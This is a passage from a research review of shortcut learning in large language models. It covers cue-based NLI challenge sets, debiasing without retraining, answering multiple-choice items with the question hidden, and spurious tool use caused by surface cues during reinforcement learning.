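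The assumption that cues are simple is reasonable for much of NLI, where spotting "not" is easier than comparing two sentences, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to hold for every dataset. Relying on it can also target the wrong feature when the task itself is simple. In film reviews, words like "excellent" are easy to learn and are also real evidence of the reviewer's opinion, as Ravuru and Srivastava argued. A weak learner would pick them up as readily as it picks up "not" in MNLI, and debiasing would then discourage the main model from using them.

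## Shortcuts in present-day large language models

BERT learned its shortcuts from labeled training sets that researchers could inspect. Most people now use a language model by prompting it, giving it instructions and perhaps a few worked examples without changing its parameters. The task may have no labeled training set, in which case the model must pick up any shortcut from another source.

One source of shortcuts is pre-training text, which may include the benchmark itself. Another is post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant and often uses reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) plants a cue at this stage by making the correct answer to each math problem equal to the problem's index number. Preference data and model-written data can also contain cues. The prompt is a third source,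 for example when it attributes an answer to a Stanford professor. Finally, the test itself can contain cues that reveal the answers, even to a model that has never seen similar questions.

### Cues or memory

A model that has memorized a benchmark can look as if it uses shortcuts, because in both cases it may get answers right when essential words are missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two by removing all nouns from NLI examples and testing eight large models. They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset with fewer known cues because its writers were trying to fool strong models. Their measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

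*R* = 100 · (*s*_damaged − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

where *s* is accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 75% keeps 74%.

The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI and only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Memorization is an unlikely explanation. In the OLMo models' public pre-training data, the researchers found text from 21% of MNLI's premises and 72% of those in ANLI's first round, but rarely found the longer hypotheses from either dataset.

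They also built 368 new examples, most with premises from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the models to have seen. Other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style examples than on the others, but this advantage reversed when the researchers removed function words, which include cues like "not".

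The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but that result comes from only 400 examples per dataset, and Grok showed the same preference as the other seven models on the new examples.

A model might rely on cues only when the sentence no longer makes sense, so testing whether cues mislead a model given the whole sentence requires a challenge set.

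### Five cues in every example

Sun and colleagues built a dataset in which several cues point to the same wrong answer. They first looked for cues that still influence GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For most cues, they took 3,000 MNLI examples, split equally among the three labels, and counted how often the model answered "entailment". A model unaffected by the cue should give that answer about 33% of the time.

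| Cue | "Entailment" answers by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise | 39.4% |
| A speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5% |
| High similarity in meaning, as measured by software | 40.7% |
| Word overlap above 0.8 | 43.1% |
| A man in a mostly male occupation (separate dataset) | 58.9% |

They then generated 6,000 examples that each contain all five cues, with the three labels equally common. In one, the premise describes a plumber named Morgan and the hypothesis is "He might build furniture to decorate the home and save costs." Templates supply the occupation, a unisex name and the speculative word. The rest comes from 200 pairs of phrases that three of the researchers checked by hand. Software then discards any example that lacks one of the cues. In a second set of 6,000, each example has three of the five cues, chosen at random.

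| Model, without reasoning | HANS | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 71.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 49.6% | 34.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls quickly as cues accumulate. But HANS has two labels and the new sets have three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on the new sets. Qwen covers 52% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on HANS, 53% with three cues and 30% with five. Gemma does better with three cues than on HANS. The drop from three cues to five is therefore much better established than the drop from HANS to three cues.

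Reasoning before answering helped far more with three cues than with five.

| Model | Three cues, direct answer | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, direct answer | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

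Qwen's score for direct answers with three cues is 59.1% here but 68.6% in the earlier comparison, so its gain from reasoning is uncertain.

The two sets differ in more than the number of cues. If the three cues are chosen at random from five, the occupation cue appears in about 60% of the first set and in all of the second. This cue also had by far the largest effect on GPT-5.1, so it could account for much of the drop.

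### Whether "he" makes an example neutral

The neutral examples depend on the same cue. In one, the premise is that Alex, a constable, patrols the city to document its architecture, and the hypothesis is that "he" probably does so. The label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. Entailed examples use the same phrase pairs, but their premises contain "he", so the pronoun in the premise is the main thing that separates the two labels.

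This is defensible as strict logic, but people usually take "he" to mean the person just mentioned. A reader who assumes this would answer "entailment" without using word overlap, length or a stereotype about constables. Sun and colleagues do not report human accuracy on the finished examples, so it is unclear how many people would choose "neutral".

Stereotypes do seem to affect GPT-5.1, though. In the separate occupation dataset, its "entailment" answers fell from 58.9% to 36.0% when a man appeared with a mostly female occupation, and its "contradiction" answers rose from 34.8% to 57.7%. A model that assumed both sentences were about the same person would not change its answers this way. With either type of occupation, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, although a third of the examples were neutral, so it got at most 19% of the neutral examples right.

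Some of the errors on the five-cue set come from entailed or contradictory examples. A model that got every neutral example wrong and everything else right would score 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4% with reasoning, so at least 3.3 points of its errors came from the other labels. For GPT-5.1, the minimum is 9.6 points. Sun and colleagues report higher error rates on neutral examples and contradictions than on entailed examples.

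But most of Claude's errors could be on neutral examples. If Claude got every neutral example wrong, it would have been right on 95% of the rest. Errors on neutral examples would also help explain why reasoning made so little difference, since thinking longer doesn't settle what "he" implies. The 63.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often cues mislead Claude.

Sun and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. The later NLI results from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis include newer models, such as Grok 4.7, but come from a different test.

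### Debiasing without retraining

Sun and colleagues also tested four debiasing methods that work on an already trained model. None of them needs a description of the cue.

- Batch calibration averages each label's score over a batch of examples and subtracts the average.
- Domain-context calibration estimates the model's preference for each label by giving it random words from the test data, then corrects for that preference.
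- UniBias finds and disables parts of the network that favor particular labels.
- Causal-guided active learning looks for examples that mislead the model, derives a description of the pattern and uses both to correct the model.

Suppose a model's average scores in a batch are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. An example with scores of 2.2, 1.8 and 0.5 would ordinarily get the answer "entailment". Batch calibration subtracts the averages, which leaves 0.2, 0.8 and −0.5, so the answer becomes "neutral".

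Each cell below gives accuracy on the five-cue set, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples from MNLI in the prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 / 56.9 | 46.7 / 59.6 | 34.2 / 39.7 |
| Batch calibration | 53.9 / 57.5 | 47.0 / 59.1 | 41.9 / 47.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 53.6 / 57.3 | 46.9 / 59.4 | 39.8 / 45.3 |
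| UniBias | 53.4 / 57.1 | 46.5 / 59.2 | 38.2 / 42.4 |
| Causal-guided active learning | 54.8 / 57.4 | 52.2 / 59.4 | 38.4 / 46.4 |

Llama gained up to 8 points, while Qwen gained at most 1.6. Three ordinary examples raised Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points, more than any debiasing method did. Combining the examples with a debiasing method gave slightly lower accuracy than the examples alone.

Calibration can work well when a model leans towards one label on every example. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of examples. Its raw answers kept only 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but a correction much like batch calibration raised this to 49%.

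The five-cue set should suit calibration too, because every example contains the same cues and they all favor entailment. The small gains for Qwen and Gemma suggest that these models barely distinguish some of the labels, which is plausible if a pronoun is the main difference between neutral and entailed examples. In ordinary data, only some examples contain a given cue, and different cues favor different labels, so one calibration correction can't fit every example.

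### Multiple choice without the question

The multiple-choice version of a hypothesis-only test shows the model the answer options without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave this test to 12 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

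In some of the 180 written reasoning traces examined on ARC, the models used shallow rules, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed a question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. On MMLU, a set of mostly college-level questions, the figures were 77% and 13%.

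A model that reconstructs the question and answers it uses some of the skills the benchmark is meant to test. However, a trace may not show how the model chose its answer, and it may have memorized the question rather than inferred it. No guess matched the original wording exactly, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the questions were in the training data. The same uncertainty applies to *From Small to Large* (2026), where the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their options.

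*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. Three models answer each item without seeing the question, then guess what the question was. An item counts as having a shortcut if the models find the right answer but their guess does not match the real question. GPT-5 judges the match, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 sampled items.

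On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items correctly without the question, but the check found shortcuts in only 6%. It found them in 31% on HellaSwag, the dataset of event endings, and in 12% on MMLU.

The check can miss cues because a model may guess the question correctly and still choose its answer by style. TruthfulQA probably has such items, since Namjoo and colleagues could often tell its true answers from its false ones by surface features alone.

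When given the question, ten models scored an average of 73% on flagged items and 77% on the others across the 12 benchmarks. Removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking, but removing items with several writing errors, such as unclear wording, moved some models by up to two places. Cues in the options may therefore matter less for comparing these models than badly written questions do.

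Deleting items that one model can answer blind, without seeing the question, doesn't protect a benchmark from a stronger model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 items from Ukraine's examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer blind, leaving 8,128. Guessing would get 25% of these right.

| Model | Accuracy without the question |
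|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for filtering) | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

Llama's score comes from a bias toward option A, which it chose on 92% of the items and which is correct on 29% of them. GPT-5.6 had almost no such bias and may be recognizing which option states real law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do alone. The right option allows "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong one allows "various" transactions. Someone who knows the Civil Code could tell these two options apart without seeing the question, so GPT-5.6's score partly reflects legal knowledge.

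Changing the format worked better than filtering. In the Swiss law benchmark LEXam, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on the benchmark, no better than chance.

### Tool calls triggered by a cue

A model can reach a correct answer by a poor method even when it sees the question. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, estimate that between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers on hard science problems come from guessing, numerical search or similar tactics. These tactics don't rely on surface cues, and what counts as a bad method is debatable. In one of their examples, a model finds six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Multiplying the primes proves that the answer is right, because every number has only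 one prime factorization.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that a surface cue does cause the unwanted behavior. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 math problems, for which Python is useful. In each experiment, they added one cue to all the factual questions, then tested the model on math problems with and without the cue.

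| Cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without → with cue | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label that looks like a web index entry | 0.9% → 40.1% | 2.7% → 22.6% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 1.2% → 21.3% | 1.8% → 9.5% |
| Instruction about formatting the answer | 0.0% → 9.5% | 1.7% → 23.4% |

GSM8K contains school math problems, and the math problems used in training come from DeepMath. After training without a cue, adding the same text raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

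The training reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not discourage unnecessary searches. A model that searched, ignored the results and solved the problem still got the full reward.

Programming cues did not have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues attached them to the math problems, the model made few extra Python calls on factual questions. They attribute this to what the model learned during training, when its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on math. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

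The formatting cue had a strong effect on search when it appeared with the factual questions at least 80% of the time, but almost none at 70% or below. BERT, by contrast, followed planted number codes that were right only 60% of the time. The threshold may not hold elsewhere, because each experiment was a single run of 30 training steps on one model.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary tool call, so a correct answer with one unnecessary search gets 0.5 instead of 1. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, classifies each call as necessary or unnecessary based on the question and the call. With this reward, the search rate on math problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not drop.

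However, the reported results for this reward cover only math problems, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. The method also needs a judge that can determine when a tool is necessary, although the judge doesn't need a description of the cue.

### Which training methods have reached this scale

Most bias-agnostic training methods remain untested on present-day large language models. Frozen weak learners, Mixed Capacity Ensembles, bias experts and Just Train Twice were tested on text with networks about the size of BERT. InterpoLL was tested on larger models, GPT-2 large and the 3-billion-parameter T5, but only when they were fine-tuned as classifiers. GRASP applies to chatbot fine-tuning, but it was aimed at unwanted personas and opinions rather than cues like those in MNLI. The four methods that Sun and colleagues tested on larger models involve no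 retraining.

Most of the older methods assume a labeled dataset and a fixed set of answers, while a chatbot writes open-ended text. Product of experts could in principle combine two models' predictions for each next word. But a small language model used as the bias model would capture grammar and common facts along with any shortcut cues, and training would then put less pressure on the main model to learn that grammar and those facts. Sanh and colleagues had a similar problem with BERT when they made their weak learner too large.
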